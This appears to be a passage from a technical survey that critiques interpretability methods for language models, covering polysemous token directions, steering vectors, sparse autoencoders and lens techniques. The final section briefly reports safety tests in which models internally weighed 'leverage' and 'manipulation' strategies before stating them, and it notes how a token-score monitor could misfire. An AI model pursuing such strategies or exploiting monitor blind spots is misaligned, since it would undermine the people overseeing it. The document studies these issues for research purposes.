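Agreement among pairs doesn't reveal what the pairs agree about. For "king" and "queen", one could estimate a direction for each reading from other words and work out how much of the difference $D=\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ it explains. The direction for sex, $g$, would come from the male⇒female list without "king" and "queen". The direction for spelling, $\ell$, could come from pairs such as "kick" and "quick", "kit" and "quit", or "kill" and "quill". With a direction $r$ for card rank, one then chooses the weights in

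$$D=a_g\,g+a_\ell\,\ell+a_r\,r+e$$

that make the remainder $e$ as short as possible. The share of $D$ that the three directions explain together is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\|e\|^2}{\|D\|^2}.$$

If the three directions are at right angles, each contributes the square of its cosine with $D$ to $R^2$. If they overlap, one can drop each direction in turn and measure how much $R^2$ falls. A substantial share for spelling or card rank would be direct evidence that the pair mixes concepts. A large unexplained remainder is normal, since any two words differ in many ways that these three directions don't cover.

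Card rank is difficult to estimate because the obvious pairs, "ace" and "king" or "queen" and "jack", each share a word with the pair under test, "king" and "queen". If the vectors for "king", "queen" and "jack" were random and equally long, "jack" minus "queen" would have a cosine of about −0.5 with "queen" minus "king", because "queen" enters the two differences with opposite signs. That overlap could hide a real card component. "Ten" and "nine" avoid it, but they are mainly number words, so there may not be enough suitable pairs.

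*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* lists the same three readings of "king" and "queen" as Nguyen and Leng, but doesn't measure them. Park and colleagues' 27 concepts include neither first letters nor card ranks, so the overlaps among those concepts can't be used to test for either. Some spelling component seems plausible, since Lee and colleagues mention a feature for words beginning with "w" that researchers found in Pythia-70M, a small open model. But that feature came from hidden states rather than output vectors.

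A small share for spelling would be hard to interpret, because unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal anyway. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. That standard deviation is 0.016 for LLaMA-2 and 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. The causal inner product strengthens this effect by whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction.

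*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tested how much such results depend on meaning. It repeated experiments on hierarchies of concepts, such as mammals within animals, where the theory predicts certain right angles. The right angles also appeared for emotions and for five nonsense categories, each of roughly 100 unrelated objects. They appeared even when random numbers replaced the trained output vectors.

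The emotion vectors are the weakest part of this evidence. Opposites such as "joy" and "sadness" share a topic and occur in similar contexts, so it isn't clear that their vectors should point in opposite directions, as the post assumes when it treats their orthogonality as suspicious. The untrained vectors are much more convincing evidence because they contain no information about language.

The post also considers the extreme case of a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening could then make all output vectors exactly orthogonal to each other, and the predicted right angles would hold perfectly for any invented categories of tokens. The effect is only approximate in real models, which have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

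A cosine of 0.01 between $D$ and the spelling direction is therefore what one would expect if spelling played no part. A badly estimated spelling direction would give the same result. If the estimate has a cosine of $\rho$ with the true direction and its errors are unrelated to $D$, the expected cosine with $D$ is

$$\cos(D,\hat\ell)\approx\rho\,\cos(D,\ell).$$

With $\rho=0.3$, a true cosine of 0.2 would be measured as 0.06. Before trusting a low value, one should check that k-word and q-word pairs not used in the estimate align with the direction.

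### Changing the context

The difference vector between "king" and "queen" is the same in every context, but what it measures can change. To test this, one could collect many contexts about monarchs, card games and chess, and compute the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in each, along with those of a less ambiguous pair such as "she" and "he". If the two sets of log-odds rise and fall together in texts about monarchs but not in chess commentaries, the vector measures sex in the texts about monarchs but not in the chess commentaries.

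A correlation can be absent for other reasons. In a chess commentary, "she" and "he" may both be too unlikely for their odds to be informative. If all the monarchs in the sample are men, there is little variation to correlate with. Park and colleagues' 15 contexts are too few and too similar for this comparison, with only one about cards and none about chess.

Steering allows a more direct check with little need for contexts, because a steering vector shifts the logits by the same amounts in every text. Ranking the whole vocabulary by $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma(y)$ shows which tokens' logits the vector raises most. A list of the most likely next words is less sensitive, because an unwanted token appears there only if the context already made it fairly probable or the steering is very strong.

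Some comparisons are more useful than others. Both sex and spelling predict that "queen" gains on "king", so that comparison cannot separate them. The log-odds below behave differently under the three readings:

| Log-odds | Vector for male to female | Vector for one card rank down | Vector for k-word to q-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" against "man" | Rise | No change | No change |
| "jack" against "queen" | Fall | Rise | Fall |
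| "quick" against "kick" | No change | No change | Rise |

A real vector would probably mix these patterns, and their relative sizes would show which reading dominates. The row with "jack" is less reliable than the rest because the word has other meanings.

Park and colleagues' lists of likely words after steering include "wife" and "female" as well as "lady" and "woman", which again favours reading the direction as sex. But all three contexts for which they give such lists are about rulers, so words about cards were unlikely to appear. The lists also contain pieces of words. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", the most likely token at a steering strength of 0.2 is "em", which Park and colleagues explain as the start of words such as "emperor". It could just as well be the start of "empress", so its high rank doesn't show whether the sex has changed.

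All these results come from an average over 11 pairs. Repeating the check with a vector from "king" and "queen" alone would show how much the other ten pairs help.

### Looking for the senses in hidden states

Another approach is to look for the senses separately. For the output "king", one could collect contexts that continue with "king", take the last hidden state of each context, and group these vectors by similarity. The hidden state at "king" itself would be the wrong one, since it predicts the following word. Separate clusters for monarchs, cards and chess would show that the same output vector is paired with quite different hidden states. Clusters can also form by genre, period or sentence structure, so someone has to read the texts in each cluster before calling it a sense.

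A sparse autoencoder does something similar without sorting contexts into groups. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions $v_i$ from a large learned set, with most of the weights $f_i$ equal to zero:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i .$$

This is close to the sparse coding that Arora and colleagues applied to word vectors. If the autoencoder works on the last hidden state, one can also split the log-odds of a pair among its features. Feature $i$ contributes

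$$f_i(h)\;v_i\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If a feature for card games contributes most in a poker manual and a feature for women contributes most in a history of England, the pair has a different meaning in each text. This test works only if the features distinguish senses.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* tested whether sparse autoencoder features distinguish a word's meanings. Its benchmark has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in another about the gap between someone's teeth. The researchers kept only words that are single tokens in GPT-2 Small. For each sentence, they found the feature with the highest activation at the shared word. Ideally, this top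 feature is the same in both sentences when the meaning is the same and different when the meaning differs.

They applied the benchmark to publicly available autoencoders for three models. The middle columns below give how often the two sentences had the same top feature. (F1 combines the share of same-meaning pairs with a common top feature and the share of common top features that belong to same-meaning pairs.)

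| Model | Same meaning | Different meanings | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 52% | 0.60 |

For Pythia and Gemma, a change of meaning makes almost no difference to the top feature. It makes a clear difference for GPT-2 Small, though the top feature still stays the same in most cases where the meaning changes. The paper suggests that researchers need to tune autoencoders separately for each model, which may well account for some of the difference between the models.

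The F1 scores make the autoencoders look better at separating senses than they are. An autoencoder with exactly one feature per word, and no information about senses, would always give the same top feature for a word. Its accuracy would be 50%, but its F1 would be 0.67, higher than the scores for Pythia and Gemma. The paper also found that a plain type of autoencoder had a higher F1 than two newer types, which other researchers had designed to reconstruct hidden states more accurately with fewer active features. This suggests that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve the separation of senses, but the finding is hard to interpret because an autoencoder can have a higher F1 without separating senses better.

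Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, has the opposite problem. The paper points out that an autoencoder with random activations would score almost 100% on it. The paper's finding that senses become easier to separate from about the sixth layer is based on this measure. Within the fourth layer, the attention output had higher specificity than other components, and the paper concludes that attention helps distinguish senses. This may be right, but the attention output also had a lower F1. Higher specificity and lower F1 would also occur together if the top feature changed easily for reasons unrelated to meaning.

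To see what the top features represent, the researchers multiplied each feature's direction by the output vectors and listed the tokens with the highest logits. For "space" in the sentence about astronauts, these tokens include "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" meaning the gap between teeth, they include "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

The results for "ball" are more doubtful. In one sentence the word means a dance, and the paper cites the token "park" as a sign of a social gathering. But the top tokens on that list are "oons", "istics" and "oon", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon", and "park" turns it into "ballpark". The feature seems to represent "ball" as the beginning of a longer word, not as a dance. The paper acknowledges that the feature with the highest activation may have nothing to do with the meaning, and suggests comparing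 all the features' activations in future work.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Agreement also helps predict how well a steering vector will work. In this research, each pair consists of two hidden states, usually from the same prompt with a desired answer and with an undesired one. The steering vector is the difference between the two states, averaged over all pairs.

The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering was more reliable for datasets in which the differences between individual desired and undesired examples pointed in similar directions, and for those in which the two kinds of example were well separated along the steering vector.

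Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They built each vector from one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. They measured success by steerability, which is how fast the logit of the desired answer rises relative to that of the undesired answer as the steering gets stronger.

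One of their predictors is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector $\mu$. It resembles the leave-one-out test, except that each difference is also part of the average, which inflates the score when there are few pairs. Another is a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the hidden states with desired and undesired answers. The numerator is the squared distance between the two group averages, and the denominator measures how much the hidden states vary within each group.

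Across datasets and layers, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. The correlation for the average cosine was almost as high, at 0.63 to 0.82. Over all models, the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.74 whether Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for dataset or for layer. A measure of how many dimensions the differences occupy predicted steerability much less well.

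These correlations are strong, and the ratio takes little compute to calculate once the hidden states are available. As Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge, though, the evidence is only correlational. It also comes from multiple-choice answers and one way of building vectors. A low score has several possible explanations. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Noisy examples or a dataset that mixes several readings of the behaviour would also give low agreement.

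### When all the pairs share a confound

A high agreement score also has more than one explanation, because a confound that all the pairs share raises it too. If every female word in a list ends in "-ess", one researcher could label the list "male to female" and another "no suffix to suffix". Both would get the same leave-one-out values, because the formulas use only the vectors and not the name of the concept.

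A simulation by Bhattarai and Alhanai does not rule this problem out, because only one feature in it differed between the two groups. They built artificial hidden states from that known feature, $v_0$, and many noise features that had the same distribution in both groups. They then measured $\pi$, the cosine between the steering vector and $v_0$. The signal-to-noise ratio predicted $\pi$ well, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but apart from sampling error and the slight overlap between features, the steering vector could only point towards $v_0$.

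Now let one other feature, $v_1$, also differ between the groups. Suppose that it is at right angles to $v_0$ and that the steering vector is $\mu=v_0+b\,v_1$, where $b$ is the strength of the confound. If the variation within the groups stays the same, with the two traces adding up to 4, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{1+b^2}{4},\qquad \pi=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}} .$$

| Strength of the confound, $b$ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Cosine with the intended feature |
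|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.45 |

A stronger confound improves the ratio, and would also improve the average cosine between the pairs and the steering vector, even though it makes the direction worse.

Steering can succeed even when the vector is confounded. If the desired answer in a multiple-choice dataset is always option A, the steering vector will contain a component for "A instead of B". Adding the vector will make the desired answer more likely on the test half too, because the same pattern holds there. In Braun's comparison of seven prompt types, the vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions depending on the prompt type but worked about equally well, which also suggests that success does not identify a single direction.

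Detecting a confound of this kind requires examples where the confound and the concept would give opposite results, such as questions where the desired answer is B. For the "-ess" list, "widower" and "widow" would work, since a direction for sex should give "widow" the higher score and a direction for suffixes should give it to "widower".

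## Concept directions from word sets and from whole contexts

If a direction mixes several meanings, a researcher can try to build a cleaner one from a larger set of words that share a meaning, or from whole sentences. A sentence usually makes clear whether "king" means a monarch or a playing card.

### Category vectors

For many concepts, no pair of words differs only in that concept. No word means the same as "dog" except for not being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate one vector for each category from the words that belong to it. The vector for mammals, for example, comes from tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger".

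They first shift and rescale the output vectors so that the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product:

$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma\big),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average output vector. Let $\mathcal{Y}(w)$ be the set of tokens in category $w$. A perfect category vector $\ell_w$ has the same product with every token in the category and none with the rest:

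$$\ell_w\cdot g(y)=\begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y\in\mathcal{Y}(w),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Park and colleagues prove that, given a suitable origin for the output vectors, a steering direction must have this property if it raises the probability of the category and changes nothing else. If "dog" had a larger product with the animal vector than "cat", steering towards animals would also make "dog" more probable relative to "cat".

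They don't expect a real model to meet this condition exactly. Their estimate is the direction along which the category's words have a high average and vary little:

$$\ell_w\ \propto\ \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w],$$

where $g_w$ is the vector of a random word from the category and $\dagger$ stands for the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The contrast between two categories is the difference between their vectors. A list of women and a list of men would therefore give a direction from male to female, and nobody would have to match "king" with "queen".

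They took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. They kept 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. They estimated each group's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. With a perfect vector, members would score 1 and all other words 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also fell to about 0.

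This is good evidence that many categories have a direction, though the test may be easier than it looks. The lists include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. Unless the split kept all forms of a word together, "dogs" could have been used to estimate the direction and "dog" to test it.

Steering also worked well on average. The vector from plants to animals raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs rose or fell by a factor of three or more.

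A group of 50 words is very unlikely to share a first letter or a card rank, so category vectors rule out two of the readings of "king" and "queen". However, they lose an advantage of pairs, where subtracting "king" from "queen" cancels the royalty they share. With separate lists, the topics have to balance overall. If the male list contains "king", "duke" and "baron" and the female list only "queen", the difference will also point away from the aristocracy.

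### Words in several categories

WordNet lists the senses of a word separately, but this does not solve the problem of polysemy, because Park and colleagues put a word into a category if any of its senses belongs there. They put "king" with people because it can mean a monarch, and with man-made objects because it can mean a chess piece. The word still has only one output vector. Under the ideal condition, that vector has to represent a person as fully as the vector for "woman" does, and a man-made object as fully as the vector for "hammer" does.

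This is a looser version of the one-concept-per-token assumption. A token can now belong to categories that no single use of it combines, but it still belongs to the same categories in every context. Suppose that in a story about poker, the next word is "king" (the card) with probability 0.3, "player" with probability 0.1, and something outside the category of people with probability 0.6. Steering towards people multiplies the weight of every word in the category by the same factor, say 5. After renormalization, "king" rises to 0.58 and "player" only to 0.19, so most of the added probability goes to a playing card. If the category's word list had left out "king", "player" would have reached 0.36.

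Polysemous words can also distort the category vector. Many animal words, such as "chicken", "lamb" and "salmon", are also words for food, so the average over animals contains some food. The covariance in the estimator helps here, because it reduces the weight of any direction along which the category's words differ from one another. To see how much, suppose that every word in the list has an animal component of 1, that a share $p$ of them also have a food component of 1, and that the words vary in all directions with a background variance of 0.1. Relative to the animal component, the food component in the estimate is

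$$\frac{0.1\,p}{p(1-p)+0.1}.$$

| Share of animal words that are also foods | Food component in a plain average | Food component in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The estimator is therefore good at removing a second sense that only some of the words have, but it can't remove one that they all share. Chess pieces would be a hard case, since "king", "queen", "bishop" and "knight" also all name people of rank, though there are too few of them to meet the minimum of 50 words. The real benefit is probably smaller than in the table. Fifty words are too few to estimate covariance well in 2,048 dimensions, so Park and colleagues use a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards equal variance in every direction. This moves the result closer to the plain average, which is what the estimator gives when the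 variance is equal.

Rare senses are a separate problem, because a word goes on the list even if only 1% of its uses have the relevant sense. If output vectors resemble the frequency-weighted sums of sense vectors that Arora and colleagues found in older word vectors, such a word's product with the category vector should be close to 0 instead of $b_w$. Averages over held-out words would hardly show this, but one could check by sorting those words by how often they have the relevant sense.

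### Words made of several tokens

Category vectors only use words that are single tokens. According to *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, these make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual version of WordNet for most models. The paper therefore represents a word by a frame, the ordered list of its tokens' output vectors. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad". Averaging the output vectors would give both words the same vector, but their frames differ because the tokens are in a different order.

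To compare two words, the method matches the first token of one with the first token of the other, the second with the second, and so on. If the words $A$ and $B$ have $k_A$ and $k_B$ tokens with vectors $a_j$ and $b_j$, their correlation is

$$\rho(A,B)=\frac{\sum_j a_j^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b_j}{\sqrt{k_A k_B}},$$

where the sum stops at the end of the shorter word. The frame for a concept is the one closest overall to the frames of all the words that WordNet lists for one sense, including translations. The contrast from man to woman is again a difference, this time between two concept frames.

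Frames partly solve the problem of reused tokens. They give the French word "est" and the English word "estuary" different representations, although both begin with the token "est". But the representations are still too similar. If every token vector has length 1 under the causal inner product and different token vectors are orthogonal, a one-token word and a two-token word with the same first token have a correlation of $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. By this measure "ad" is close to "admit", although their meanings are unrelated.

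The evidence that frames capture meaning is also fairly weak. Over 99% of words consist of linearly independent token vectors, which the method needs, but a handful of random vectors in thousands of dimensions would almost certainly be independent too. Words also have positive projections onto the frames of their own concepts, while random frames have projections near zero. But each word helped form the concept frame it is compared with, so some positive projection would appear even if the words had nothing in common.

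*Frame Representation Hypothesis* mentions that a word with several senses appears in several of WordNet's groups, but the word has the same frame in each. The concept frames for "king" the monarch and "king" the card can therefore differ only through the other words in their groups. Some of these are translations, which help more in some languages than in others. French uses "roi" for the monarch, the card and the chess piece, so it does little to separate these senses. It does have different words for the queens, "reine" for the monarch and "dame" for the card. For "bank", French has "banque" for money and "rive" for rivers. Translations should generally work better for homonyms, which tend to share a spelling by accident in one language, than for related senses, which often share a word in many languages.

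### Senses in hidden states

Adding more words to the set does not change the output vector of "king", so it can dilute the word's other senses in the resulting direction but not remove them. Hidden states change with the text, so a direction computed from them could in principle represent one sense alone, provided the hidden states separate the senses.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, take directions from the hidden states of single words. They argue that running the word "France" through a model produces a vector that gives the direction for France in any other text, including texts that only mention "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Their proof requires the word to express its feature "maximally and unambiguously", which is much the same as the one-concept-per-token assumption, but applied to an input word instead of an output word.

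"Apple" does not meet this requirement, and Saurez and colleagues used it as a test case. They collected sentences that describe one of four fruits or one of four companies without naming it, such as "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity". They took each sentence's vector from the output of an individual attention head in Llama-3 8B, and gave the sentence the label whose direction had the largest product with that vector. With no training, the best head got 59% right for fruits and 80% for companies, compared with 25% for guessing. When they combined the two datasets, accuracy was 69% with a single label "Apple" for both senses, and 65.7% with the separate labels "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". They conclude that both meanings coexist in the representation of "Apple", and that the context changes the strength of each.

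The 69% result cannot show that the model separates the two senses of "Apple", because a sentence about the fruit and a sentence about the company both count as correct when they get that label. At most, it shows that one direction can serve for both senses, as one would expect if that direction were a mixture of the two.

The 65.7% is more relevant because confusing the fruit with the company now counts as an error. This also makes the task harder, so the small drop isn't evidence against separate senses. If the two runs differed in nothing else, and the combined dataset kept all 50 sentences for each class, the 3.3-point gap would correspond to about 13 confusions among the 100 sentences about the fruit or the company. But the label directions also changed, so the errors could be of any kind. Measuring the separation would require counting how many descriptions of the fruit got the label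 "Company Apple" and how many descriptions of the company got the fruit label. Even a low count would be hard to interpret, since the sentence about Newton shares the word "fruit" with its label.

Scott and colleagues compared hidden states at the ambiguous word itself. They began with 190 pairs of sentences for homonyms, such as "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb, and 97 pairs for words whose meaning has branched out over time, such as "mouse" and "cloud". For each model, they kept only the pairs that led to clearly different next-token predictions. This excludes words the model fails to disambiguate, so the results show how models separate senses when they succeed, but provide little evidence of how often they succeed.

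The table gives their results for homonyms, with the layers in three groups. The distances are one minus the cosine between the hidden states in the two sentences, given as means for GPT-2 and medians for the others. The overlap comes from the patching experiment, in which the researchers copied the hidden state at the ambiguous word in one sentence over its counterpart in the other and ran the remaining layers. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence they had copied from.

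| Model | Distance: early, middle, late | Overlap after patching: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

These overlaps are for transplants in one direction, and transplants in the other direction gave similar figures. An overlap of around 30% in the early layers means very little, because the selected pairs could share up to 40% of their most likely tokens without any patching.

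The near-total overlap in the late layers is the least informative result. A model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state alone, so if the researchers read the predictions at the patched position, as the overlap suggests, replacing the hidden state after the final layer necessarily reproduces the other sentence's predictions. The middle-layer result is more informative because the remaining layers can still use the earlier words of the original sentence, yet most of the predictions match the other sentence's. The hidden state at the word therefore seems to carry much of what the model has computed from the context by that point.

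It is less certain that this information is specifically about the word's sense. One patching pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A left-to-right model has read the same words in both sentences when it reaches "bank", so its hidden states there are identical and transplanting them would change nothing. If "bank" was the patched position, this pair can't have contributed to the effect. The distances come from a separate set of sentences, some of which avoid this problem. For example, in the sentences that begin "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud", the word that indicates the sense comes before "cloud".

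Scott and colleagues checked whether word order alone could explain the distances in Llama. They compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat" and found median distances of 0.11 to 0.22, far below those for homonyms. But the reordered sentences share all their words, while the homonym pairs differ in topic and vocabulary. A stricter control would compare the same sense of a word in two unrelated sentences, such as "bank" meaning a riverbank in both. Without that control, some of the distance measured between senses may reflect differences that exist between any two texts.

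In the experiments, distances between senses peak in the middle layers, so these layers may be the best place to look for clusters of senses when building directions from hidden states.

### SAND: directions from contrasting prompts

Hidden states reflect the context, so a researcher can compute a concept's direction from the hidden states of contexts that differ in that concept. Park and colleagues defined steering directions this way in 2023, but computed them from output vectors because suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find. Nguyen and Leng object that one token pair has several readings, so they use contexts and accept that each pair of contexts will be imperfect.

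Their method, Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences or SAND, starts with pairs of prompts. For truthfulness, one prompt in a pair contains a correct answer to a question and the other a false one. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the hidden states for pair $i$ at some layer. A matrix $\Psi$ sets the geometry and can be either the identity, which changes nothing, or $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}$, which corresponds to the causal inner product. Scaling each transformed difference to length 1 gives

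$$u_i=\frac{\Psi\delta_i}{\|\Psi\delta_i\|}.$$

Nguyen and Leng assume that these unit vectors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. Its density is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu\cdot u)$, where $\mu$ is the mean direction and $\kappa$ measures how closely the vectors cluster around it. The log-likelihood of all the pairs together is then

$$\kappa\,\mu\cdot\sum_i u_i+\text{a term without }\mu .$$

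Since $\mu$ has length 1, this is largest when $\mu$ points the same way as the sum of the $u_i$. Undoing the transformation gives the direction in the model's own space:

$$\hat\lambda\ \propto\ \sum_i\frac{\delta_i}{\|\Psi\delta_i\|}.$$

SAND weights all pairs equally, whereas the common alternative averages the differences without scaling them, so pairs with longer differences count for more. For truthfulness and for utility (which of two scenarios is better for the person in it), SAND with either choice of $\Psi$ gave nearly the same directions as the plain average, especially from the middle layers on. Nguyen and Leng suggest that this is because a model's hidden states lie within a narrow cone.

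On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with tempting false answers, SAND's truthfulness direction gave higher accuracy than a principal component, a direction along which the data vary the most. The SAND direction came from six questions, each with a correct and a false answer, and replaced the principal component in an existing procedure. Averaged over three LLaMA-2 chat models, accuracy was 62.3% with SAND and 60.7% with principal components, and SAND was ahead by 1.3 to 2.0 points in each model. Asking the models directly gave 32.3% or 47.2%, depending on the method.

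The comparison does not include the plain average, which would probably have scored about as well because the two directions are so similar. The gain over principal components may therefore have little to do with the statistical model. The result does show that a direction from contexts can work for a concept that has no token pair, which addresses one of their two complaints about the older framework.

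It bears less on their other complaint, ambiguity. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote the false answers in the six examples, while the correct ones came with the benchmark, so the difference between them could reflect who wrote the answer as well as whether it is true. The accuracy on TruthfulQA suggests that authorship doesn't dominate the direction, but six pairs are too few to rule out a contribution. The formula doesn't prevent such mixing either, because it assumes a single mean direction. If half of the pairs express one concept and half express another at right angles to it, the most likely $\mu$ lies between the two, at 45 degrees to each. A low estimate of $\kappa$ would be a warning in that case, but, like other tests of agreement among differences, it would miss a confound that all the pairs share.

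Nguyen and Leng also repeated the steering experiment from "king" to "queen". SAND moved the log-odds in the intended direction for both male to female and lower to upper case, while the principal component moved them in the wrong direction. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so this failure may only mean that the vector needed to be reversed. The experiment doesn't test whether context resolves the ambiguity, because each prompt was a single word from the 2023 lists followed by a space, which leaves the sense of "king" open.

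The test is also somewhat indirect because the hidden states are taken after "queen" and a space, where the model predicts the word that follows "queen" rather than "queen" itself. A direction built from these hidden states presumably raises the model's score for "queen" because texts about queens go on to mention other female words.

A real test would use full sentences to build two directions, one from texts about monarchs and one from chess commentaries. The prompts in each pair would differ only in whether they involve the king or the queen. If context resolves the ambiguity, the monarch direction should raise "woman" relative to "man", and the chess direction should not. Both directions could still include the change of word from "king" to "queen". Sentences such as "The monarch raised his hand" and "The monarch raised her hand" avoid this, though "his" and "her" also differ in spelling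 and frequency. Context can fix the sense of a word, but the writer of the prompts still has to make sure that nothing else differs within a pair.

### Separating spelling from meaning

The attention-head method of Feucht and colleagues could help separate spelling from meaning. In Llama-2 7B, they found one matrix, $L_m$, that transforms hidden states in a way that improves analogies about meaning, and another, $L_t$, that allows arithmetic on word forms. If these matrices separate meaning from spelling in "king" and "queen", then after $L_m$ the difference between the two words should be close to the difference between "man" and "woman" and unrelated to the one between "kick" and "quick". After $L_t$, it should be the other way round.

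The first half of this seems more likely than the second. The heads behind $L_t$ copy whole tokens, and a model receives "king" as an integer, without its letters. Arithmetic from "code" to "coding" shows that $L_t$ preserves something about word endings, but not that it has a direction for first letters. The change from "k" to "q" might therefore be absent from both results. That would be fine for a researcher who wants the direction for sex, since $L_m$ only has to remove the spelling.

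The method might be more useful for removing the effect of suffixes. Averaging can't remove the "-ess" of "actress" and "waitress" if enough pairs share it, but a transformation that keeps meaning and discards form could. To test this, one could apply $L_m$ and then compute the direction for sex twice, once from pairs with the suffix, such as "actor" and "actress", and once from pairs without it, such as "uncle" and "aunt". If $L_m$ removes the suffix, the two directions should be more alike than they were before the transformation.

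However, $L_m$ and $L_t$ are separate transformations whose outputs need not add up to the original hidden state, so they don't by themselves split the log-odds of "queen" against "king" into meaning and spelling parts.

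## What the ambiguity means for reading and steering models

Researchers mostly use output vectors and concept directions to find out what a model is computing or to change what it writes. They make the one-concept-per-token assumption whenever they treat the name of a token as the name of a concept. The amount of harm this does depends on the method. Some failures that seem to result from polysemy would occur even if every word had a single sense.

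### Attributing a prediction to parts of a model

Each attention head adds a vector to the hidden state, and so do the model's other components. Apart from a final rescaling, the last hidden state is the sum of these vectors, $\lambda(x)=\sum_i c_i(x)$. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" therefore split into one score per component:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\sum_i c_i(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

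Attribution by logit difference gives a head's exact direct effect on the log-odds between two tokens. A head with a score of 1.5 directly adds 1.5 to those log-odds, whatever the text is about. A researcher who concludes from the score that the head represents sex is also assuming that each token stands for one concept.

The story about a card game at court shows how this conclusion can be wrong. Changing the topic from cards to monarchs raised the probability of "queen" from 0.70 to 0.86, although the monarch was no more likely to be a woman. The log-odds rose from 0.85 to 1.82, so if a single head caused the change, it would score 0.97 and look like a gender head even though it only tracks the topic.

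Scoring the head on "woman" minus "man" would probably expose the mistake, since a move from cards to monarchs shouldn't favor either word. The example shows that the error is possible, but it isn't clear how often it occurs in practice.

### Reading hidden states as lists of tokens

The logit lens multiplies a hidden state from an earlier layer by the output vectors, as if it were the last hidden state, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that this works in late layers but gives uninterpretable lists in early ones, where the model uses different coordinates. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix

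$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. Each token $y$ has one direction per layer, roughly $J_\ell^\top\gamma(y)$, and the token's score is the dot product of this direction with the hidden state.

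In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" ranked first in the J-lens lists for several layers. The token alone could mean the colour, which would suit a painting, but "lemon" and "fruit" also appeared, so the fruit is the obvious interpretation.

A list of tokens will often show which sense of a word is meant, but a single token's score cannot. Gurnee and colleagues also use single scores, to check whether a chosen token passes a threshold. In their safety tests, "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens while models were considering strategies they had not yet stated. An automatic monitor that flagged high scores for "leverage" would presumably also flag a report on corporate debt.

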